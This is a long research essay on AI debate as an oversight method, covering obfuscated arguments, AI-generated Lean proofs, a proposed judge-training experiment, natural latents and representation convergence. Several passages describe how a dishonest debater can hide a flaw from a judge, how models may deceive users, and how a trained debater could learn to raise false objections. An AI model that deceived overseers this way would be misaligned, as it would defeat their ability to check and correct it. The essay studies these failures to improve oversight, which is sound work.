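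The "lack" example shows a problem with using one machine to judge another's explanations. "Lack" worked as an instruction to a model, but a human judge would have learned nothing from it. The teachability filter in the chess study has the same weakness because it measured what a network could learn. A better test of a coined word would give people a definition and some examples, then ask them to predict what the model will do in new cases. If they predict no better than people who never learned the word, the word hasn't conveyed the concept.

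### Proofs that people could check before they could understand

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved a series of famous mathematical conjectures, and mathematicians often knew that a theorem was true before they understood why. They could know this because many of the proofs came with versions in Lean, a language in which every definition, statement and inference has a precise form. A small program checks that each inference follows from earlier ones by fixed rules and reports where any inference fails.

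Lean checks every leaf, and a leaf that is merely asserted shows up as a gap, so an obfuscated argument cannot pass. Alice could never complete a Lean proof that RSA-2048 is prime, because she would have to prove that there is no factor in an interval that contains one.

Finding an error is mechanical in this setting because the work grows only in proportion to the proof's length and the program applies its rules without needing to understand the proof's subject. So neither an impractically long search nor a missing concept can keep the program from finding a flaw. Both can still make the proof hard for people to understand.

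The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, is an extreme case. According to Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221*, it appeared as 17 million lines of Lean with no paper in ordinary language. Two Lean organisations certified it within about a day. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 24 years of full-time work to read it. But the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the proof seems to draw on the full strength of two existing fields, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. Experts know both fields well, so the immediate obstacle is the proof's length and lack of any explanation.

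The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture looks more foreign. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does. The proof was one of 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that nearly all of them had apparently not yet been understood by any human.

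His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for many years towards a proof of the conjecture. She could not read the paper without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and when she asked an AI system what one component was supposed to guarantee, the system had to piece the answer together from all over the text. She also found that the proof relied on what she called "some alien craziness", a recursive code (a scheme for encoding information) unlike those that people had tried.

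Her complaints describe at least two separate problems. Better writing would fix the scattered claims and irrelevant citations. The strange code might reflect a real gap in human concepts, although she was reacting on the first evening and hadn't had time to study it. She also suspected there might be another proof that uses a code people find natural. If so, a system trying to persuade a human judge could choose that proof.

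### Who understood first

Specialists quickly began to understand some of the other proofs. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which concerns two sums that look nearly alike. For a two-by-two table of numbers with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. There is a fast way to compute the determinant of larger tables. The theorem is that there is no fast way to compute the permanent using only addition and multiplication, because the number of operations needed grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

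NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic's documentation stated, "No human mathematician has checked the proof". Two independently written programs had checked it. A day later, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow outlined how the proof works. It adapts a tool called Strassen's asymptotic spectrum to divide the problem into two cases. One case needs an argument about the rank of a matrix, which is how many of its rows are independent of one another. The other uses diagonalization, which constructs something that differs from every item on a list. Fortnow had surveyed that technique in 2000.

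Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, also recognised diagonalization, but stressed how little he understood so far. He thought there was probably an explanation of how the proofs get around a known obstacle to such results, but he couldn't yet give it. Recognising a proof's main ingredients takes much less understanding than following it line by line, and neither is the same as being able to explain why nobody found it earlier.

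The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture says roughly that on most random inputs a quantum computer can't be exponentially faster than an ordinary one. Physical Superintelligence, a startup, proved it using an unreleased Anthropic model and announced the result on 6 November, after showing the proof to specialists. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) names four readers at Stanford, Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had proved a special case in August. Aaronson, who had posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote that he didn't fully understand the proof but considered it correct, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*. He pointed both to Lean and to the explanation the leading researchers had given.

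People can do more than follow a machine's idea; they can also simplify it. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster algorithm, based mainly on AI-generated ideas, for the classic problem of finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Aaronson quotes their account of carefully checking the AI's work and then simplifying it, which would have been hard to do without understanding it well.

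In these cases, the first people to make progress already had most of the concepts they needed. Four experts who had just solved part of a problem could read a proof of the whole problem, while one of the two people who posed it relied partly on the experts' explanation. This suggests that background knowledge matters a lot even when nobody disputes the answer. A debate judge chosen for knowing nothing about the subject, as in the 2020 physics games, would start with far fewer of the necessary concepts.

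These proofs are weaker evidence about knowledge that has no argument behind it, because AI companies publish theorems when they have proofs. If a model assigns a high probability to a conjecture for reasons it can't turn into a proof, mathematicians get no Lean file to study. Published proofs therefore leave out the knowledge that would best support the conceptual explanation, much as the teachability filter did in chess.

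### What Lean leaves to people

The proof checker Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but a person still has to confirm that this is the statement they care about. For the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, the startup's documentation left this task to human readers, according to Infobae. Lean did not check the accompanying paper, and one theorem in it used a result by other researchers that nobody had translated into Lean.

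For a mathematical conjecture, this step is usually short, because a specialist can compare a page or so of definitions with the published version. For practical questions, it can be most of the work. In the refund program, a programmer could write down the rule that the total refunded to a customer never exceeds the total paid, and a proof checker could confirm that the code follows it. But the checker couldn't determine whether store credit ought to count as a refund. If the programmer left store credit out of the definition, customers could still collect twice even though the proof was correct.

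Other questions have no agreed axioms from which to derive an answer, such as whether a noise comes from a worn bearing, whether a drug is worth testing, or whether a research plan is promising. One could write down assumptions about bearings and noises and prove the conclusion from them, but the debaters would then dispute whether those assumptions are true of this car. Lean can't settle that, so they would need the judge again, and the problems of search and missing concepts would return.

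### A test that would separate the two explanations

An experiment could distinguish the explanations by changing one thing at a time. Suppose researchers have a set of questions with known answers, on which an honest debater is right and confident but keeps losing to an obfuscated argument. They could keep the debaters the same and teach the judge the concepts that the honest debater relies on. Or they could keep the judge the same and give the honest debater more computation. The explanations predict different results:

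| What restores the honest debater's wins | Most likely reason for the earlier losses |
|---|---|
| More computation, but not teaching | The flaw was too costly to find |
| Teaching, but not more computation | The judge lacked the concepts needed to see it |
| Either one | The concept was a shortcut for a long search |
| Only both together | The search was costly, and the judge couldn't follow its result |
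| Neither | The knowledge has no usable argument, or the teaching or computation was too weak |

The case in the third row is a real possibility. In the chessboard puzzle, someone who doesn't think of colouring can still try every arrangement and show that the dominoes won't fit. If many ordinary disputes were like this, asking which explanation was true would make little sense, and developers could choose whichever remedy required fewer resources.

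Chess would do for a first version. The question might be which of two moves is better, and a very long engine search would supply the answer. The debaters would be AI systems that can both play and explain themselves, with a limit on how many positions they may examine. Club players would judge. They could be divided at random into groups:

1. Some judge without any preparation.
2. Some first spend ten hours on examples of the concept that the honest debater uses.
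3. Some spend ten hours on unrelated chess lessons.
4. Some have no lessons, but judge debates in which the honest side may examine 100 times as many positions.
5. Some have the relevant lessons and judge debates with the larger search.

The third group controls for the possibility that any ten hours of chess might make someone a better judge. The debaters would also need to know what each judge had studied. Otherwise an honest debater would keep arguing in the old terms, and the lessons would appear useless. Keeping the debaters fixed therefore means using the same systems with the same search limit while letting their arguments change.

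Before each verdict, the honest debater should privately name the claim it thinks is false. This distinguishes two kinds of loss that look the same to the judge. If the debater named the false claim and still lost, it had found the flaw but couldn't convey it to the judge. Naming the wrong claim means it hadn't found the flaw, perhaps because the argument was framed in terms that didn't fit its own concepts.

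Some debates should be about sound arguments, with the dishonest side alleging a hidden flaw. Teaching could make judges more willing to believe any complaint that uses the new concept, which would raise the honest side's score when the argument is flawed and lower it when the argument is sound. The examples should therefore come from positions that someone has checked independently, and the debaters shouldn't choose them.

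The experiment would have to be much bigger than the grandmaster study. If the honest side wins half its debates at first, researchers would need about 93 debates per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70% at the 5% significance level, or about 465 debates for five groups. The actual number would be higher because verdicts from the same judge or about the same concept tend to be correlated.

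Another version could use machine-checked proofs. Researchers would take a readable proof that has a Lean counterpart, change one step so that it no longer follows, and have a dishonest debater defend the altered text. They would know exactly where the error was. They would give some judges a short course on the proof's least familiar technique and vary the honest debater's computation as before. For VP ≠ VNP, the course might cover the asymptotic spectrum.

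But tests in mathematics could understate how much concepts matter in other fields. A judge can often confirm that a step doesn't follow without knowing what the terms mean, as in the debate about functors. Even if teaching made no difference there, it might make a large difference in medicine. Chess has a similar bias, since enough search can in principle settle any position. A fairer test of knowledge that rests on experience would need cases where the answer is later established independently of the argument, such as photographs of skin lesions followed by biopsies.

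Each existing study covers part of this design. Schut and colleagues taught people a machine's concepts, but nobody was trying to mislead them. The 2020 physics games had skilled liars, but the judges weren't taught anything. Kenton and colleagues' side experiment separated recognising a wrong answer from convincing a judge that it was wrong, but they didn't teach the judge anything either.

The 2020 games would be the easiest to extend, because Barnes and Christiano's argument trees about icebergs and train tracks already exist, and so do the physics courses. Researchers could give the same trees to judges who had just studied the relevant principle and to judges who hadn't. Separately, they could give some honest debaters an afternoon to find the flaw and others a month.

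## What each explanation implies for natural abstractions

The two explanations of obfuscated arguments have very different implications for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The differences are easier to see with an exact version of it. John Wentworth, the alignment researcher who proposed the hypothesis, has been working with David Lorell on an exact version whose central object is the natural latent.

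Suppose the shop from the refund example prints two receipts for each order. Both show the order's currency, and each has its own random serial number. The currency is a natural latent because it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once you know the currency, neither receipt tells you anything more about the other.
- Redundancy: either receipt alone reveals the currency.

The first condition rules out descriptions that leave out too much. If you know only that the currency is European, the receipts are still linked, because if the first is in euros, so is the second. The second condition rules out descriptions with unnecessary detail, such as the first receipt's serial number, because nobody could read that number off the second receipt.

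Most real cases meet the conditions only approximately. Two separate regions of a gas at equilibrium give almost the same estimate of its temperature, and their molecules are otherwise nearly independent. Likewise, the first 500 rolls of a loaded die and the next 500 give similar estimates of how the die is loaded.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about translation. Suppose a person and an AI system make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and each has a concept that satisfies mediation. By the theorem, the AI system's concept is guaranteed to determine the person's, whichever such concept the system uses, if and only if the person's concept is a natural latent.

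In one half of the proof, the AI system's concept must contain everything that can be learned about one receipt from the other, or mediation would fail. The currency can be read off either receipt, so the system's concept must contain it. The other half uses two possible systems, one whose concept is the entire first receipt and one whose concept is the entire second. Both concepts satisfy mediation. If the person's concept can be worked out from each of them, then it can be worked out from each receipt alone, which is what redundancy requires.

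The theorem allows for some error, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits of entropy. (The result of a fair coin toss has one bit.) In their example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The batches usually agree, but they may not if the coin is nearly fair. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows only the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

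### Three separate quantities

Entropy measures how much someone would still have to guess with unlimited time to calculate, not how long the calculation would take. Suppose both receipts show a number like RSA-2048 instead of a currency. One observer's concept is the number itself, and another's is its pair of prime factors. Both are natural latents, and each determines the other with zero bits of uncertainty. Getting the number from the factors takes one multiplication, but getting the factors from the number requires factoring. So the theorem can guarantee that a translation exists even when nobody can carry it out. Wentworth and Lorell point out that two agents who want to communicate must also work out which words refer to which natural latents.

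The hypothesis is more ambitious than the theorem. In a 2024 essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth describes a world where it basically holds as one in which most human concepts translate faithfully into a strong AI system's terms, and the translations aren't extremely long. This is a claim about the first of three quantities that matter in debate:

1. The length of a concept after translation into the other party's terms.
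2. The length of an argument written in concepts that everyone shares.
3. The cost of finding an error in that argument.

One of these quantities can be small while the others are large. "No whole number from 2 to the square root of RSA-2048 divides it" is a short claim in words the judge understands, but finding a counterexample requires factoring the number. A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis could be enormous, but checking it for errors would be mechanical. "This dog has a husky's ears" is also a short claim, but it becomes very long when it has to be expressed in pixel values for a blind judge.

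An argument's length does affect how much work it takes to find a flaw. If each of a thousand steps uses a concept that takes a million operations to spell out, a judge without that concept has a billion operations to check. Shared concepts would remove that expansion, but the judge would still have to find a bad step among the thousand. The argument that people can redo any machine computation with only a polynomial slowdown is also about length, and it puts no useful limit on how much work the search takes.

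### What debate can do in each case

Whether the judge shares the concepts and whether an honest debater can afford to find the flaw are separate questions, so there are four cases:

| | Finding the flaw is affordable | Finding the flaw is unaffordable |
|---|---|---|
| The judge shares the concepts | The honest debater shows the judge the flaw and wins | The judge can refuse to rely on fragile arguments, but loses the true ones too |
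| The judge lacks the concepts | The honest debater wins only if the dispute narrows to something the judge understands | Debate gives no reliable verdict |

The refund program with the bad line 212 belongs in the top left because Bob knew where to look and the judge knew what a refund was. The only problem to fix in this case is the judge's occasional carelessness.

The factoring debate belongs in the top right. Teaching the judge more about division would not help. Developers can instead require debaters to write out their arguments in full, use prover-estimator debate to remove the reward for hiding a flaw, or give the honest side more computing time. More computing time works if the search is merely long, but fails if it is as hard as factoring.

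The bottom left covers two situations. Debate works if the honest debater needs the concept only to choose which claims to contest, as with colouring in the chessboard puzzle. It fails if the judge needs the concept to assess a leaf claim, as with the mechanic who hears a worn bearing. Training the judge or measuring how often the debater is right might help in the second situation. More computing time wouldn't, because the debater already knows which claim is false.

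Training could make that situation worse. If a debater loses whenever it raises a true objection in unfamiliar terms, it may learn to raise false objections in familiar terms instead.

In the bottom right, both lessons and computing time would be needed. A developer who provides only one may see no improvement and wrongly conclude that it was useless. Until both are available, it is safest not to accept any verdict on such questions or take any action that depends on one.

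### What a stuck debate reveals about shared concepts

Obfuscated arguments alone don't refute the natural abstraction hypothesis, because they first appeared in debates between people, and Barnes played both sides in the dispute about the two water pipes. The hypothesis says only that capable minds tend to arrive at the same useful concepts, not that everyone already has them all, so it is consistent with the possibility that a concept no human has yet thought of may have made the flaw obvious.

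A stuck debate could still be weak evidence against the natural abstractions hypothesis. Suppose you give the hypothesis a 50% chance, and you expect debates on some set of hard questions to get stuck 60% of the time if it is true and 80% if it is false. One stuck debate should then lower your estimate to 43%. Your estimate would fall further only if you could tell that the debate got stuck for lack of a concept.

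Proving the natural abstractions hypothesis would not eliminate obfuscated arguments either, because they can arise even when everyone shares the relevant concepts. Everyone in the factoring debate, for example, understands division. Proof might make such arguments rarer, because an AI system that thought in human terms would probably miss fewer errors in arguments written for people.

Refuting the natural abstractions hypothesis would do more damage to debate, because the judge's decisions at the leaves would be less reliable even where flaws are easy to find. Suppose the debaters and the judge all use the word "safe", and their meanings agree on every familiar case but differ on new ones. The debate could reach a leaf in a few rounds and end in a confident verdict about the wrong property. An overseer might see no sign of this, whereas when search is the problem, the overseer at least sees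 that the debaters can't settle their dispute.

A judge could still check some leaves without sharing any deeper understanding with the debater, such as a long division or whether a conclusion about functors follows from its premises. How useful debate would still be depends on how many important questions end in leaves like these.

### Hidden flaws and the redundancy condition

None of the works discussed here compares obfuscated arguments with natural latents, so the comparison that follows is this reference's own analysis.

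We can treat an argument's leaves as the parts of a system and its soundness as the variable to recover. Suppose the obfuscated argument with 1,024 leaves is equally likely to have no false leaf or exactly one, and we split the leaves into two halves, as with the die. Redundancy would require each half alone to reveal whether the argument is sound. But someone who checks all 512 leaves in one half and finds them true should still think there is a one in three chance of a flaw in the other half. Averaged over all outcomes, about 0.69 bits of the original one bit of uncertainty remain. Someone who checks only one leaf still has almost the whole bit left.

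So a flaw hidden in one leaf fails the redundancy condition. It fails mediation too. If you know that there is exactly one flaw, finding it in the first half tells you that the second half is clean, so the halves are still linked. (A weaker form of redundancy asks only that the answer survive the loss of any one leaf. An argument with a single flaw nearly passes on average, because the missing leaf is rarely the false one, but it fails completely when it is.)

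By comparison, if 200 of the 300 drug studies are favourable, someone who sees a random half should find about 100 favourable ones. If only 100 are favourable, they should find about 50. The typical error is only four, so either half is almost always enough to tell which total is right.

Redundancy is similar to stability, the condition in prover-estimator debate that small errors in the subclaims should rarely overturn the conclusion, but an argument can have either property without the other. Suppose all 300 studies of adults favour a drug, but only 60 of 300 studies of children do. Sixty of the favourable results would have to be wrong to overturn the overall majority, so the argument for the drug is fairly stable. But it isn't redundant across the two age groups, because someone who saw only the studies of children would reach the opposite conclusion.

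Suppose an office has 100 copies of one bridge inspection, and the argument for the bridge's safety is that every copy records a pass. The inspector's finding is highly redundant because any copy reveals it. The argument is still unstable, because one misprinted copy makes it fail. A debater could make it stable by claiming only that most copies record a pass. But if the inspector was wrong, all 100 copies repeat the mistake, and neither redundancy nor stability would reveal it.

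The repair suggests one way natural latents could help with the computational problem. If the answer to a question can be recovered from many separate parts of the evidence, an honest debater may be able to build a stable argument for it. But this requires the answer itself to be redundant, whereas the natural abstraction hypothesis is about the concepts used to state it. For example, "prime" is a widely shared concept, but whether RSA-2048 is prime can't be recovered from half of its possible divisors.

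### Where Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree

In his 2024 essay, Wentworth looks for the smallest difference in belief that would explain why he is more hopeful than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects superhuman AI to end in catastrophe. His best guess is that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects AI systems to think in deeply alien terms, at least where it matters. Wentworth gives a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this. If Yudkowsky is right, Wentworth thinks nearly every technical approach to alignment fails, because developers can't give a system instructions that its own concepts can't faithfully express.

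Wentworth first tells this story with concepts that can't be translated at all, then calls that an oversimplification. He expects that translations in such a world would be long, so developers would need very high precision to get one into a system. His worry is therefore about the first of the three quantities.

In the first comment below the essay, Yudkowsky distinguishes three kinds of concept. He expects some overlap between human and AI concepts that serve purely to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI system. He expects less overlap in concepts tied to what a system can do, and least in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. His example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". Ease isn't a property of the environment, and a system that never experiences effort may have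 no such category. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. He allows that even this concept might have a counterpart in an AI system.

On this view, the leaves would be most reliable where overseers need them least. "This function refunds the customer twice" is a prediction about a program, whereas "The overseers could understand and correct this plan" depends on what people find easy and what they would want to correct. Yudkowsky regards human values, and a system's willingness to accept correction, as heavily reflective.

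One reader objected that a system that predicts people well will need to represent what they want and what confuses them, so human reflective concepts should appear in it as ordinary facts about humans. That seems right, and it would give an honest debater something to translate. But it would help a dishonest debater just as much, since the human simulator in the vault example uses a good model of what people find convincing. Yudkowsky also suspected that his larger disagreement with Wentworth was about whether developers can reliably point a trained system at any goal, even when a short translation exists.

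The dispute over reflective concepts has continued with newer models. In *Dialogue*, a 2026 conversation about whether goodness is a natural abstraction, the researcher davidad says that leading language models came to grasp such a concept somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The other speaker replies that neither people nor models have found one, and that models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt. Davidad concedes that models still often try to deceive their users, and compares them to a student who understands calculus but makes mistakes in the exam. His confidence rests largely on long conversations with the models, and he thinks question-and-answer benchmarks can't capture what he sees. A sceptic has little to check because this knowledge, like a mechanic's, is tacit.

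### Whether checking is easy

Although Wentworth thinks shared concepts are likely, he doubts that people can check an AI system's work. In a companion essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that Paul Christiano is more optimistic about delegation because he thinks solutions are generally easy to verify. Wentworth puts the chance that they are at about zero. He expects that careful research on almost any object in his house, such as his keyboard, desk or refrigerator, would reveal a defect that makes his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't notice these defects when he bought the objects, so the makers had little reason to fix them. He expects alignment research done by AI systems to be bad in ways that people similarly fail to notice.

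Several readers rejected this account of Christiano's view. One wrote that Christiano's claim is that verification is easier than generation, which can be true even if both are hard. A person can tell that a bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one. A hidden defect in the bottle counts against this claim only if making a better bottle would have been easier than finding the defect. Another reader, who also thought verification is typically easier, said the essay didn't characterise Christiano well. Christiano didn't reply there.

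In an earlier exchange with Wentworth, he had argued that finding a security hole in a program can be extremely hard, because an attacker needs only one hiding place and the defender has to search everywhere. But he thought that AI systems can do the searching, and that a real hole is usually easy to confirm once somebody reports it. He asked for an example of a vulnerability that people would struggle to confirm even after someone had pointed it out. Wentworth answered that if such cases were common, people would mostly fail to notice them, and suggested that unreliable jury verdicts are indirect evidence that they exist. Another participant pointed out that juries can be unreliable for other reasons.

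Obfuscated arguments don't fully fit either side's view. As Christiano says, a correct report of the flaw would be easy to confirm, but nobody can produce one. He helped discover this problem, so he presumably doesn't believe that checking is always easy. His premise is enough when an honest system can find the flaw, but not when the overseer needs to know that there is no flaw, because another may remain even after many have been confirmed and repaired.

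Wentworth's examples of hard checking include both kinds. In one, 100 workers build a product that works only if all of them do their jobs correctly. When it fails, the worker who made one connector can't tell whether he caused the failure, because finding the faulty part would be a large project. This has the same structure as an obfuscated argument, since the flaw is hard to find even though everyone involved may understand every part.

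In another example, Wentworth wants the refrigerator that is best by his own long-term values. He says the problem is outside NP because he has no idea how to write a test for the right answer. A reader replied that complexity classes don't apply here. Counting the solutions to a logical formula is probably outside NP too, but anyone can describe a slow method for doing it, whereas nobody can describe any method for finding the best refrigerator. That is a conceptual failure, though an odd one, because the concept Wentworth can't spell out is his own. An AI system might share that concept perfectly and still be unable to prove to him that it did.

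The readers also disagreed about how many properties have to be hard to check before delegation fails. One accused Wentworth of moving from the modest claim that some properties are hard to verify to the bold claim that most important ones are. He replied that one property is enough if people's survival depends on it, and listed three such properties: whether a system is strategically deceptive, whether it builds another AI system, and whether its notions of "human" and "dead" extend to new cases as ours do. The critic answered that people can detect some forms of deception, and that each detection is evidence about the training process. Both points seem sound, but Wentworth's matters more as systems become powerful enough for one undetected failure to be fatal.

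He still held this position in *The Plan*, a 2025 update on his research. He expects to hand some work to AI systems if time is short, but thinks human understanding will be the bottleneck because someone has to tell real progress from slop.

### Whether representations converge

Wentworth and Lorell cite neural networks as evidence that minds converge on common concepts. Part of that evidence comes from *Position* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. The hypothesis is that AI models move towards one shared statistical model of reality as they improve, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. In 2026 several teams re-examined the measurements behind it.

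The usual test uses 1,024 pictures with captions. A vision model turns each picture into a long list of numbers, and a language model does the same with each caption. Researchers then check whether pictures with similar lists also have captions with similar lists.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the similarity was an artefact of model size. Larger models produce longer lists and have more layers from which to pick the best match, and both raise the score by chance. They measured this effect by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then corrected the real scores for whatever similarity remained. The correction reduced the correlation between a standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and removed the trend with model size. For agreement about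 which items are nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubted even that in *Back into Plato's Cave*. Among only 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be another car because there is nothing closer. Among millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When they enlarged the pool to 15 million, agreement between vision and language models about the ten nearest neighbours fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still agreed 35–62% of the time. Agreement between pictures and text held steady only when the neighbourhood grew with the pool, to 1% of all items. They also found that recent language models with higher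 reasoning scores are no longer more similar to vision models.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) responds to Gröger's team with evidence of agreement beyond close neighbours. For each model, the researchers found the shortest network of links joining all the items, then compared which links the models shared. Better models shared more links across the whole collection, but this trend flattened when the distances also had to match. An item's link to its nearest neighbour is always part of the shortest network, so Koepke's question about larger pools also applies to this measure.

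These results favour shared broad categories over shared fine distinctions, at least between pictures and text. For debate, that would make "this is a car" a safer leaf than a subtle judgement about two similar cars. The results don't settle the natural abstraction hypothesis. Two models can give the same concepts different neighbours and still be perfectly translatable, just as a catalogue can match every book in a library shelved by author to its copy in one shelved by subject. Agreement between models can also mislead, because models that learn from records made by people may converge on human habits of description instead of anything in nature.

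Comparisons between models and people are more relevant to debate, and their results are mixed. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that vision models that perform better are more similar to one another and to the human visual cortex. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on published psychology experiments, looked for signs that superhuman accuracy makes a model less human-like. In the subset of experiments where accuracy could be compared, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched human answers better when it was more accurate relative to people. The correlation was 0.72, with an uncertainty range of 0.19 to 0.93.

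Evidence from chess is less favorable to natural abstractions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) detected well-defined human concepts in a chess model's early layers with 80–85% accuracy, but typically with only 50–65% accuracy by the fifteenth layer. The later layers may use alien concepts, or they may discard information the model no longer needs to choose a move.

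The finding most relevant to leaves comes from puzzles that ask for the rule behind a few examples. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) sorted 914 rules written by three AI models. Of these, 686 were correct and used the intended idea, 158 were correct but used some other idea, and 70 were wrong. People also wrote unintended rules, but theirs seemed to depart from the intended idea in different ways than the models' did. A judge who saw only the answers would have had no reason to suspect the 158 rules, and would learn of the difference only on a new case where the two ideas gave different answers.
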